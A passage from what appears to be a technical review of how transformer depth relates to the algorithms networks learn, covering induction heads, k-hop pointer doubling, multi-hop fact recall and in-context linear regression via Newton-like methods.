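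The layer count leaves out some of what the new construction requires. The guaranteed gap between an exact match and a near miss shrinks as 1/3^k, which is about 1 in 6,600 at k = 8, so the weights need more precision as k grows. The two layers are attention layers, and between them is a feed-forward network with three stages, each with its own normalisation, which is more than a standard transformer layer contains. A variant that also normalises queries and keys needs only two stages. If a standard two-layer transformer fails at k = 20, the cause could be training, precision or the smaller feed-forward network.

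### What training does with the heads it has

*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head, but only for k = 1 and in a simplified network with most of the parts already in place. In its experiments with a two-layer, single-head network trained on third-order chains of 0s and 1s, attention in the first layer increases over the three preceding positions and drops to zero beyond them, as in the construction. The attention maps support this part of the account, but they don't show whether the feed-forward network performs the subtraction.

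Training may produce a different solution when more heads are available. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer networks with two heads in the first layer on second-order chains with five possible tokens. The networks used both first-layer heads, although one can do the job. One head learned to copy the previous token and the other the token before that, as in the older construction with k heads. This happened even in a standard transformer with a feed-forward network.

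The trained networks' second layer also differed from the constructions above, which count only exact matches. It often gave some weight to positions where just one of the two tokens matched. With five tokens there are 25 possible pairs, so in a short sequence the current pair may have appeared only once or twice before, or never. In one version of the task, pairs that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, and the networks gave more weight to a match on the most recent token. A hand-built network with only two adjustable numbers, one for each token's weight, predicted about as well as the fully trained ones.

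### Choosing how far back to look

In an ordinary Markov task, the relevant tokens are always at the same distances. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied a task where the distance varies. The next token depends on a single token one, two or three positions before it. This distance, the lag, is constant within a sequence but differs between sequences. The transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights and only has to infer the lag.

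Their construction has three layers:

1. At each position, a head attends to the tokens one, two and three places back, in proportion to how likely each is to lead to the current token. This gives evidence for each lag.
2. Several heads gather the evidence from the whole sequence.
3. A head attends to the position that the best-supported lag picks out and copies its token, from which the output layer calculates the probabilities for the next one.

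The second layer needs several heads because neighbouring positions store their evidence in overlapping slots. Position 10 records its evidence for lag 2 in the slot for position 8, and position 9 uses the same slot for lag 1. A head that added the two would mix up the lags. Each head therefore reads only every third position, and three heads cover the whole sequence. With one head, the construction still works but uses only a third of the evidence.

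D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion trained two-layer networks with every combination of one or three heads per layer, and all of them failed. Three layers worked, and adding more brought no improvement. We would expect this if the task took three steps, and it is better evidence for a minimum than the three-layer construction alone. But the paper does not prove that two layers must fail. The introduction also describes the failed two-layer networks as attention-only, and the feed-forward network made two layers enough for order-k induction, so a two-layer network with a larger feed-forward part might succeed here too.

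A proof that two layers are too few would also have to account for sequence length. A sequence with a lag of at most three is a special kind of third-order Markov chain, so a two-layer network could ignore the lag and count what followed earlier occurrences of the last three tokens. This would work well in a sequence of many thousands of tokens. The experiments used sequences of 128 tokens with five possible tokens, so each of the 125 possible runs of three appears about once on average, which is far too few for counting to work well. Any lower bound would therefore have to concern how efficiently two layers can use a short sequence.

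Chen and Zou (2024) prove in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* that a one-layer attention-only network can memorise sequences but can't answer questions from examples in the prompt or recognise abstract patterns. A two-layer network can do both of the tasks that one layer can't. For a harder task that combines these two, they say only that a network "may" need three layers.

In a version with five lags, performance improved as the second layer received more heads, up to five, and then stopped improving, as the construction implies. But trained networks with a single head in that layer did better than the single-head construction. They combined the evidence more efficiently, in a way that D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion could not interpret. The difference in width was even larger. The construction keeps every intermediate result separate, so with three lags each position holds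 1,064 numbers by the third layer, while trained networks could match the best possible performance with a width of 64.

### Four heads where three would do

Trained networks can also use more layers than they need. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied a retrieval task that repeats induction D times, finding what followed A, then what followed that token, and so on. Muşat proves that this takes at least log₃(2D) layers under the simplifying assumptions that a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. For D = 3 the bound is about 1.6, so at least two layers are necessary.

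Muşat trained three networks on the task with D = 3, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. Each network relied on only four of its 12 heads, and three would have been enough. In one network, for example, a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11. In all three networks, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, as in ordinary induction, but the rest of the circuits differed greatly.

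To check these circuits, Muşat replaced the attention patterns of the useful heads with idealised versions and those of the other heads with fixed, uninformative ones. The error stayed below 0.05, on a scale where always answering zero would give about 1. Removing any one of the useful connections then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except that removing a connection made by the first useful head left it between 0.05 and 0.1. These ablations support the claim that each of these networks depends on its four heads. But it would probably be wrong to predict that a three-layer network with one head per layer must fail, although Muşat did not train one on this task.

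Training puts little pressure on a 12-layer network to use few heads, and the way these circuits form may also leave some redundancy. Muşat followed the training of a 24-layer network with D = 4. An induction head for the first step appeared abruptly after about 450 passes through the data. Heads for the later steps then appeared one after another, each reusing the earlier ones. A circuit built up this way need not be as compact as possible.

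This sequence depended on what the network had to output. In the successful runs, it had to output every token in the chain, so it earned some reward for the easy first step before it could do the rest. When Muşat asked for only the final token, with D = 3, all 64 networks failed, although they had one to eight layers with eight heads per layer. Failure even at eight layers suggests a problem with training rather than too little depth, as with Wang and colleagues' full-length chains.

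## Chained lookups: each added layer doubles the reach

An induction head performs one lookup. Some tasks need several in a row, each starting from the result of the last. A network could use another layer for each lookup, but with a faster method, each added layer doubles the number of lookups the network can chain. The two methods require very different depths, so training networks of several depths should help show which one they learn.

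### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define a task that repeats induction k times. One hop starts at some position, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the token there, and moves to the position just after it:

hop(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which token j − 1 is the same as token i

The network has to make k hops and output the token where it lands. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. Take the sequence

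| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | E | C | D | B | C | A | B | A |

From the final A, the first hop finds the A at position 7 and lands on the B at position 8. The second hop finds the earlier B at position 5 and lands on the C at position 6. The third lands on the D at position 4 and the fourth on the E at position 2. So the answer is B for one hop and E for four. A fifth hop is impossible because there is no earlier E.

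### Hop by hop, or by doubling

Both methods begin with the two-layer induction circuit. This circuit runs at every position at once, so after two layers each position holds a pointer to where its first hop leads.

In the hop-by-hop method, the final position then follows one pointer per layer. It reads position 8, which points to position 6, then reads position 6 in the next layer, and so on. The method takes k + 1 layers for k hops.

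The faster method, pointer doubling, also updates the pointers at all the other positions:

| Position | One hop leads to (after layer 2) | Two hops lead to (after layer 3) | Four hops lead to (after layer 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | none |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 2 | none | none |

In layer 3, position 9 reads position 8 and copies its pointer to 6, which is two hops from the start. Position 6 gets its own two-hop pointer in the same layer, so when position 9 reads position 6 in layer 4, it advances two more hops instead of one. After a fifth layer the pointers would span eight hops, and after a sixth, 16.

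Sanford and colleagues state the depth this requires as

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their construction uses one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k or with the length of the sequence. For a k that isn't a power of two, the network keeps a second pointer and builds up k from its binary digits.

The formula is right for powers of two, but the steps in the proof don't seem to support it for values of k between them. Under the formula, three layers are enough for k = 3. But after two layers each position holds only a one-hop pointer, and joining two of these in the third layer gives only two hops. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down fixes this. L layers can then handle up to 2^(L−2) hops, whereas the published formula would allow 2^(L−1) − 1.

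### The lower bound and its conjecture

Sanford and colleagues' lower bound on depth relies on a proof and a conjecture. They prove that a cluster of computers, each with too little memory to hold the whole input, can imitate a transformer of limited width using a number of message rounds proportional to the number of layers. Under a well-known conjecture in parallel computing, such a cluster needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell whether N points are joined into one ring or into two rings of half the size. If the conjecture is true, the depth required for k hops must grow at least in proportion to log k.

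The bound applies when width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. It supports logarithmic growth but leaves the constant of proportionality open, so we can't use it to prove a specific threshold, such as that five layers must fail at 16 hops.

Doubling also yields predictions about attention variants, because each position has to fetch one particular pointer from anywhere earlier in the sequence. Kernel-based attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, compresses the keys and values into a fixed-size summary before using the query. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on the conjecture, that a network with this kind of attention needs either at least k layers or a size that grows in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is now the sequence length. They prove similar results for recurrent networks and for attention restricted mostly to a sliding window. *Fast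 attention mechanisms* (2025) describes another variant that takes less compute but should keep the advantage. It searches approximately for the keys nearest to each query, and can do the k-hop task with logarithmic depth and a width that grows more slowly than the sequence length.

These proofs have little bearing on small networks. For k = 16, k⁶ is about 17 million, so the bound on kernel-based attention matters only for sequences of many millions of tokens. Sanford and colleagues used standard attention in their training runs.

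### The depth sweep

They trained GPT-2-style networks with two to six layers, a width of 128 and four heads per layer. Each 100-token input began with the number k, followed by letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter twice in a row. Each network had to handle every k from 0 to 16. Training ran for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, with 32 new sequences per step.

| Layers | Largest k, hop by hop | Largest k, doubling | Largest k, published formula | Largest k solved |
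|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 31 | 16 (largest tested) |

With two or three layers, the hop-by-hop and doubling methods predict the same result, so a sweep of only those depths could not have distinguished them. At five and six layers, the hop-by-hop method falls far short of what the networks achieved. The results also fit doubling better than they fit the published formula, although Sanford and colleagues describe the match to the formula as exact.

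The three-layer network had an error of at most 1% for one and two hops, but its error rose quickly with more hops. The two-layer network got at least 10% of tokens wrong on everything beyond a single hop. However, Sanford and colleagues list only one network for each combination of settings, so we don't know how much these limits would vary between seeds.

### What the attention heads follow

The relation between depth and reach is indirect evidence for an algorithm, so Sanford and colleagues also looked at where the heads attend. In the doubling construction, the first layer attends to the previous token, and layers two to six follow pointers spanning 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops. When they examined the six-layer network on a 16-hop example, one head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and the heads they selected in the later layers followed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops.

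The 3 in place of a 4 means the network had not learned the construction exactly. With four heads per layer, it has other ways to combine 16 hops. One head in the last layer followed one, three, five or seven hops depending on k, which makes sense if the last layer adds whatever hops are still missing from the total.

On four-hop problems, which the four-layer network solves, its heads follow one hop in the second and third layers and two in the fourth, as expected. This pattern breaks down on 16-hop problems, where the network gets 61% of tokens wrong, compared with about 75% for random guessing. A head in the second layer still follows one hop, but attention in the deeper layers doesn't closely match any number of hops.

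Attention patterns alone don't show whether later layers use what a head copies. Activation patching could test this. If they do, replacing the two-hop pointer at an intermediate position should change the four-hop answer in a predictable way.

### Width, parameters and a loophole

The deeper networks in the sweep also have more parameters. Sanford and colleagues trained a second set with a width of 256 and eight heads, which helps separate the effects of depth and parameter count. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer.

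Parameter count doesn't explain the depth effect. The narrow six-layer network has 1.21 million parameters and solves 16 hops. The wide two-layer network has 1.61 million but performs roughly like a narrow three-layer network, which solves two hops. This comparison doesn't isolate width, though, because the wide network also has twice as many attention heads.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) separated depth from parameter count more cleanly by applying the same layers several times (looping), which adds depth without adding weights. They trained networks on the same kind of task with four letters and 256 tokens, where guessing gives at least 25% accuracy.

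| Network | Accuracy at 16 hops (%) | Accuracy at 32 hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Two layers | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| Three layers | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| Six layers | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| One layer, applied six times | 99.9 | 99.5 |

The looped layer nearly matches six separate layers, though it has only a sixth of their parameters. We would expect this if the extra layers mostly repeat one operation, as every layer after the second does in pointer doubling. A hop-by-hop algorithm would also repeat one operation, but with six layers it would reach only five hops.

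The same table is evidence against a strict threshold. Under the doubling rule, a model would need six layers for 16 hops and seven for 32, but three layers reach 97.2% at 16 hops and six layers solve 32 hops almost perfectly.

Sanford and colleagues suggest why their shallow networks did better than expected on long chains. The width of 128 is larger than the context of 100 tokens, so one position can gather the entire sequence into its own vector, and the feed-forward network can work out the answer there without further layers. The theory gives each position unlimited computing power, so depth matters only if the width is limited. A real feed-forward network is much less powerful, but it may do part of the work.

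The small alphabet makes this easier. In a random sequence drawn from four letters with no immediate repeats, a hop moves back three positions on average, so 16 hops cover only about 50 tokens. A stricter test would use a much longer context, a larger alphabet and a width well below the length of the chains. If doubling is the only practical method, shallow networks should no longer partly succeed on that test.

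### Whether training finds the doubling solution

Sanford and colleagues' networks did not always learn to double their reach with each layer. With 3,000 fixed training sequences, they performed almost as well as with an unlimited supply. With 1,000, they overfitted and failed on most values of k, but the six-layer network still did fairly well at three hops. Its attention suggests that it followed one hop at a time, in layers four, five and six. The four-layer network had only two layers that followed single hops, and did well at two hops but badly at three. The same architecture can therefore learn either method, depending on how much training data it gets, and a sweep run only on the small training set would have supported the one-hop-per-layer explanation.

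Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems probably matters too. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer networks with a width of 256 on one value of k at a time, with up to 65,536 examples. Four layers are enough for four hops if each added layer doubles the reach. The networks learned one hop at every length up to 256 tokens, but they learned two hops only in sequences of eight tokens, and never learned three. A shortage of data probably wasn't the cause, because 3,000 sequences were enough in the mixed task. The set-ups differ in other ways, including how they encode position, but the result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that learning from full-length chains alone takes exponential effort.

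Wang and colleagues' positive result is specifically about doubling. Their training data can start with short chains and double the length at each stage, so the network learns one doubling at a time. Other researchers have used similar methods. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a five-layer network for a two-hop task and sometimes asks it for the result of the first hop instead of the second. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) adds longer chains only after the network has reached 95% on shorter ones, and calls the largest k the network masters the "learnable recursion depth".

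However, training on easier examples first does not guarantee that a network will learn doubling. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave networks the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and asked which node lies H steps from a given start. Training began with H = 1 and gradually extended to 15. A network that uses doubling should need about six layers. But at a learning rate of 10⁻³, no network with a total depth of eight or less solved the task, and neither did any ordinary network with up to 32 layers. Several looped networks with a total depth of 32 solved it.

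Reducing the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ allowed an ordinary 32-layer network to solve the task with four of five seeds, and a 16-layer one with one of five. The earlier failures at those depths were therefore a training problem.

Sesodia and colleagues also tested which nodes a simple linear readout could recover at the position just before the answer. For a four-step question, doubling would extend the reach at that position from one step to two and then to four, so the third node would not need to appear. In a looped network that solved the task, all the intermediate nodes appeared in order, a few layers apart. In the 32-layer network, they appeared in quick succession between layers 26 and 30. Neither pattern looks like pure doubling. Patching showed that the looped network uses these intermediate states to produce its answer.

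Doubling also extends to problems in which paths branch. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study networks that search a graph by following one path and backing up when it fails. For L ≥ 3, they construct L-layer networks that can look 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. The width has to grow with the number of nodes because a position now tracks a set of reachable nodes instead of a single pointer. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find a search algorithm, but only for two layers, which is too few for any doubling.

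### When the facts are in the weights

The k-hop task puts all the information in the prompt, but language models often have to chain facts they learned in training, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" If Jennifer's instructor is Robert, his name doesn't appear in the question, so there is no position for Robert where a pointer to his teacher could already be stored. A network could merge "teacher" and "instructor" into a single relation before applying it to Jennifer, but it would have to represent the result for every possible person, which would take a lot of width. The circuit account therefore suggests that the network will work through the relations one hop at a time.

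Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested this with invented people and relations. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on all the individual facts and some of the possible questions, then asked it new questions. Patching a network trained on four-hop questions showed that it made the hops in sequence. Changing the first intermediate person mattered most in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in layers two and three, and changing later people mattered in later layers.

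They also varied the depth, using a smaller set of 250 people and ten relations. In each case, there was enough training data for the 12-layer network to succeed.

| Hops | 2 layers (%) | 3 layers (%) | 4 layers (%) | 5 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops. At a threshold of 90% accuracy, the networks need three, four and five layers for two, three and four hops, or k + 1 layers for k hops. But elsewhere they count a task as learned at 80%, and at that threshold the networks need three, four and four layers, as doubling predicts. The sweep covers too few hop counts to distinguish linear growth from doubling, so the case for hop-by-hop lookup depends on the patching.

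Their lower bound doesn't settle the matter either. On the assumption that where the network attends doesn't depend on the person in the question, they prove that for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of heads. With 16-bit numbers and the 12-layer network's width of 768 and 12 heads, the right-hand side stays below one until k reaches about 1.2 million. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow with k if everything else stays fixed, but it places no restriction on a four-hop question.

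Data was a more serious obstacle than depth. With 500 people and 20 relations, the network learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, but it needed ten times as many for three hops and 100 times as many for four. The main cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues always used the same relations for the first two hops, 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions too. Training on shorter questions first reduced the data needed for four hops from 100 times the two-hop amount to five times. Mixing short and long questions helped much less, which suggests that mixed training may not work as well on other tasks as it did on the k-hop task.

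On the smaller set, bigger networks with up to 770 million parameters still needed five times the original amount of data for three hops and 20 times for four, the same as the 12-layer network.

### Large language models

There is no good evidence so far that large language models follow the doubling law. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) considers a two-hop version of Sanford and colleagues' mechanism, in which the model combines facts in the prompt before retrieving the result at the question. It describes this mechanism as hypothetical and contrary to its observations.

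Altabaa and colleagues gave k-hop problems to five pretrained models, with three worked examples in each prompt and step-by-step reasoning switched off. At a length of 128, none of the models reached the 90% accuracy that counted as success, even for a single hop. One hop takes only two layers, so lack of depth can't explain the failure. The models may not have recognised the task from its description, or their training may not have prepared them for sequences like these. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved the k-hop problems up to that length. It could then write down intermediate results instead of having to complete the whole chain in one pass through its layers.

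Saunshi and colleagues found that, in language models with about a billion parameters, benchmark accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, counting repeated passes through looped layers. Tasks that involve more reasoning benefited more. Each doubling of depth therefore added a roughly fixed amount of accuracy, which is almost the reverse of the doubling law in the k-hop task, where one more layer doubles the length of the chain a network can handle. The benchmarks mix many kinds of question, and the number of lookups each question needs is unknown, so the trend can't show how far an extra layer extends a chain.

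## In-context regression: using depth to tell two algorithms apart

Numerical algorithms can differ in depth even more than hop-by-hop lookup and pointer doubling do. One method may solve a set of equations in about ten steps while another needs more than a thousand. The best-studied example in transformers is linear regression.

### The task and the two candidate algorithms

A prompt for in-context linear regression consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x. Each x is a list of d numbers, and each y is a weighted sum of those numbers, y = w · x. The experimenter draws new weights w for every prompt. The network's own trained weights stay fixed, so to predict y for the new x, it must compute w, or something equivalent, as the prompt passes through its layers.

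The standard solution is least squares:

w = S⁻¹Xᵀy, with S = XᵀX

X is a table with one row per example, and y lists the answers. Attention can easily do the multiplications, but inverting S is hard. The two accounts differ on how the network handles the inversion.

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

new w = w − η × (Sw − Xᵀy)

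where η is the step size. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues show how one layer can perform one step. Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns a head's scores into weights. The query is the new x, the keys are the examples' x's, and the values are their y's. The head returns the sum of yⱼ × (xⱼ · x) over all examples. Apart from the factor η, this is the prediction after one gradient step. Each example's position does the same calculation and subtracts the result from its own y, leaving the part that the current w doesn't explain. The next layer continues from there, so K layers perform K steps.

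Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers behave more like iterative Newton's method. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S and improves it:

new M = 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

Suppose there is one unknown and S = 4, so the inverse is 0.25. Starting from M = 0.1, Newton's method gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The shortfall, 1 − SM, starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003, because each iteration squares it. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 only multiplies the shortfall by 0.6 at each step. From the same start, k Newton iterations get as far as 2^k gradient steps, much as k rounds of pointer doubling cover 2^k hops.

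### What each algorithm predicts about depth

With many unknowns, S stretches some directions more than others. The condition number κ is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. Gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the most stretched direction, so in the least stretched direction each step removes only about 1/κ of the error. To bring the error down to ε, the two methods need roughly

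gradient descent: κ × ln(1/ε) steps

Newton: log₂ κ + log₂ log₂(1/ε) iterations

For κ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, gradient descent needs 100 × 13.8, or about 1,400 steps. Newton's method needs 6.6 + 4.3, or about 11. These figures ignore constants, which can matter. Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from a multiple of S instead of a multiple of the identity matrix, which doubles the first term and brings the total to about 17.

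*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) predicts that a transformer using gradient descent needs on the order of κ layers, so if κ rises tenfold, it needs ten times as many. If each layer instead performs one iteration of Newton's method, three or four more layers should be enough for the same increase. With gradient descent, each added layer eventually removes a constant fraction of the remaining error, while with Newton's method, each layer roughly doubles the number of correct digits once the estimate is close.

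### Reading the layers of a trained network

Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and ordinary softmax attention. The prompts had up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. To measure progress at each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on each layer's output. They then found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, gave prediction errors that best matched each layer's.

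From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations. Layer 4 best matched 5 iterations, layer 5 matched 8, layer 6 matched 10 and layer 7 matched 14. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew much faster, from about 50 at layer 6 to about 200 at layer 7 and several hundred at layer 8. Overall error similarity was high for both methods (0.991 for Newton and 0.957 for gradient descent), so the evidence for Newton comes mainly from the steady number of iterations per layer.

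Gradient descent needs hundreds of steps because 40 random examples in 20 dimensions don't cover every direction equally well, even though the x's in this test had no preferred direction. For large problems with this ratio of examples to dimensions, random-matrix theory gives κ ≈ 34, which means about 470 gradient steps for an error of 10⁻⁶. With only about 20 examples, S is far harder to invert.

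Fu and colleagues also made the problem harder by stretching half the directions, so that the covariance of the x's had a condition number of 100. They chose new directions for each prompt. Gradient descent now took about 2,000 steps to converge, but the network's final prediction still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. A 12-layer network that took one gradient step per layer could not have produced that prediction.

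For comparison, they trained a ten-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a limited memory forward. Its first layer predicted as well as its last, and its error was about the same as that of Newton's method after five iterations. This shows that training a new readout for each layer doesn't automatically produce steady improvement. The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as an algorithm that updates after each example would.

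Newton's method isn't the only algorithm that fits the results. BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, also advanced by a steady number of steps per layer. Conjugate gradient, which needs on the order of √κ × ln(1/ε) steps (about 140 in the example), was slower than the network. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses the error's curvature as well as its slope.

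### Why three iterations per layer?

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. Three layers set up the first estimate, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers produce the prediction. A 12-layer network built this way would perform four iterations, but the trained one matched about 20. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs only k + 3 layers, which still allows only nine iterations in 12 layers. Neither construction rules out a design that needs fewer layers, so neither conflicts with the observation, but the trained network can't be using either one as written.

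Giannou and colleagues suggest one reason a layer might do more than one iteration of Newton's method. A linear attention layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, so it can triple the highest power of S. One step of Newton's method roughly doubles that power, and one step of gradient descent raises it by one.

| Layers or iterations | Highest power, linear attention | Highest power, Newton | Highest power, third-order Newton |
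|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 27 | 15 | 53 |

Third-order Newton is a variant that cubes the shortfall at each iteration instead of squaring it. Tripling the power amounts to about 1.6 doublings, so by this count a linear attention layer is worth at most about 1.6 Newton iterations in the long run. Three iterations per layer would multiply the power by eight. Softmax and feed-forward networks aren't limited to polynomials, so Fu and colleagues' network may have had other ways to speed up. It could also have learned a better starting point. In the example with κ = 100, Newton spends about 13 of its 17 iterations getting close enough for the rapid final phase. Training on one kind of data could produce weights that shorten this earlier phase.

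The rate of three iterations per layer also depends on the network. Fu and colleagues trained a version with one head per layer instead of eight. It still improved steadily, but the improvement started at a later layer and was only two iterations per layer, with layers 7, 8 and 9 best matching 9, 11 and 13 iterations.

Their width experiment used 12 layers, one head and 20-dimensional data. Networks with a width of 32 or 64 came close to least squares, while narrower ones did not. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their construction, whose width grows in proportion to the data dimension d. But that construction stores both x and its product with the current estimate at each position, which takes at least 2d = 40 dimensions, so a network of width 32 can't hold both in separate dimensions. It can hold x and y, which take 21, and one algorithm that needs only those also converges as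 fast as Newton's method.

### A gradient descent that converges like Newton

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that trained networks with several linear attention layers usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They described what these networks did as GD++, a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also changes the x's:

new x = x − γ × Sx

This shrinks the most stretched directions more than the others, so the problem becomes easier from layer to layer. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that GD++ needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) layers, the same rate as Newton. In their proof, γ is one third of the inverse of the largest stretch, recalculated for each layer. If κ starts at 100, it then falls as follows:

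100 → 45 → 20 → 9.3 → 4.4 → 2.3 → 1.4 → 1.07 → 1.003 → 1.00001

One more layer brings κ within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, and a single gradient step then solves the problem almost exactly. This takes 11 layers, the same as the rough estimate for Newton's method.

Depth can therefore rule out plain gradient descent, but it can't distinguish GD++ from Newton's method. Whether GD++ counts as gradient descent depends partly on how the term is defined. Fu and colleagues cite the result to support their own claim, because GD++ in effect approximates the inverse of S.

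### Training networks of different depths

A depth sweep trains a separate network at each depth, which differs from reading out successive layers of one network. A 12-layer network is trained only on its final answer, so its fourth layer need not hold the best prediction that four layers could produce, whereas a four-layer network trained from scratch is optimized to produce that prediction. Fu and colleagues reported networks of only two depths, 12 and 24 layers. Both converged in the same accelerating way, which shows that the result isn't peculiar to 12 layers but doesn't show how many are needed.

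Changing the depth may also change the algorithm. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that trained networks match different standard methods depending on their depth and the noise in the data. A depth sweep could therefore compare networks that use different algorithms.

Vladymyrov and colleagues retrained the model at every depth from one to seven layers, using linear attention with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt had 20 examples in ten dimensions. In the second version of the task, they added noise to the y's and drew a new noise level for each prompt. The losses in that version are relative to a method that is given the noise level.

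| Layers | Loss without noise | Reduction from previous depth | Loss with unknown noise, GD++ only | Loss with unknown noise, all weights free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | – | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 7-fold | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 22-fold | 0.344 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 74-fold | 0.344 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 910-fold | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 660-fold | 0.344 | 0.044 |
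| 7 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 110-fold | 0.344 | 0.047 |

Without noise, each added layer helps more than the one before, up to the fifth. Plain gradient descent can't do this, because on data of this shape it would in the long run only about halve the loss per layer, even with the best step size for each layer. This is stronger evidence against plain gradient descent than the layer-by-layer readout, because each network was trained to do as well as its depth allowed. The smaller gains after the fifth layer are harder to interpret, because the losses are so small by then that rounding and training difficulties may dominate. The table also gives only the best of five seeds, so it doesn't show how reliably training succeeds.

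Without noise, networks restricted to GD++ performed about as well as networks with all their weights free. With unknown noise, the restricted networks stopped improving after three layers, while the unrestricted ones kept improving until about the sixth. Vladymyrov and colleagues analysed the updates and found that the unrestricted networks, unlike GD++, can take smaller steps when the data are noisier and can scale the answer down. So a depth sweep can distinguish two algorithms with the same convergence rate if the task requires something that only one of them can do.

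Giannou and colleagues ran a similar sweep with one to six linear attention layers, a width of 64 and four heads. The models' predictions lay between those of ordinary and third-order Newton after the same number of steps, which fits their argument about powers of S, but performance hardly improved beyond four layers. They attribute this to training, because nobody had a good method for training linear transformers with more than five or six layers.

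Using a small network's size to rule out an algorithm is risky too. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a small linear attention network that had to fit a slope and an intercept was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent. The network seemed too simple to perform four steps, since an existing construction used a larger network for only two. The paper interprets the network as implementing a closed-form solution instead. This may be right, but there could also be a more compact way to perform four steps.

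### What the weights of linear-attention networks show

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithm in the weights. They trained linear attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. The matrices had condition numbers of around 1,000. Reducing the heads from eight to one per layer hardly changed the error. The remaining weight matrices were almost diagonal, and three numbers per layer were enough to describe them. Written as a formula, each layer's update was GD++, extended to predict several values at once.

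Lutz and colleagues then ran this formula alongside the networks. The average squared difference between the formula's internal states and the networks' stayed below 6 × 10⁻⁴ at every layer. This agreement identifies the algorithm much more precisely than a matching convergence rate does. They also proved that the formula converges at a second-order rate, with only a logarithmic dependence on κ.

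They repeated the experiment with five-dimensional queries and keys instead of 20-dimensional ones. The network used the same update but applied it to a random five-dimensional projection of the data. The narrower attention reduced the computation per layer but didn't change the algorithm.

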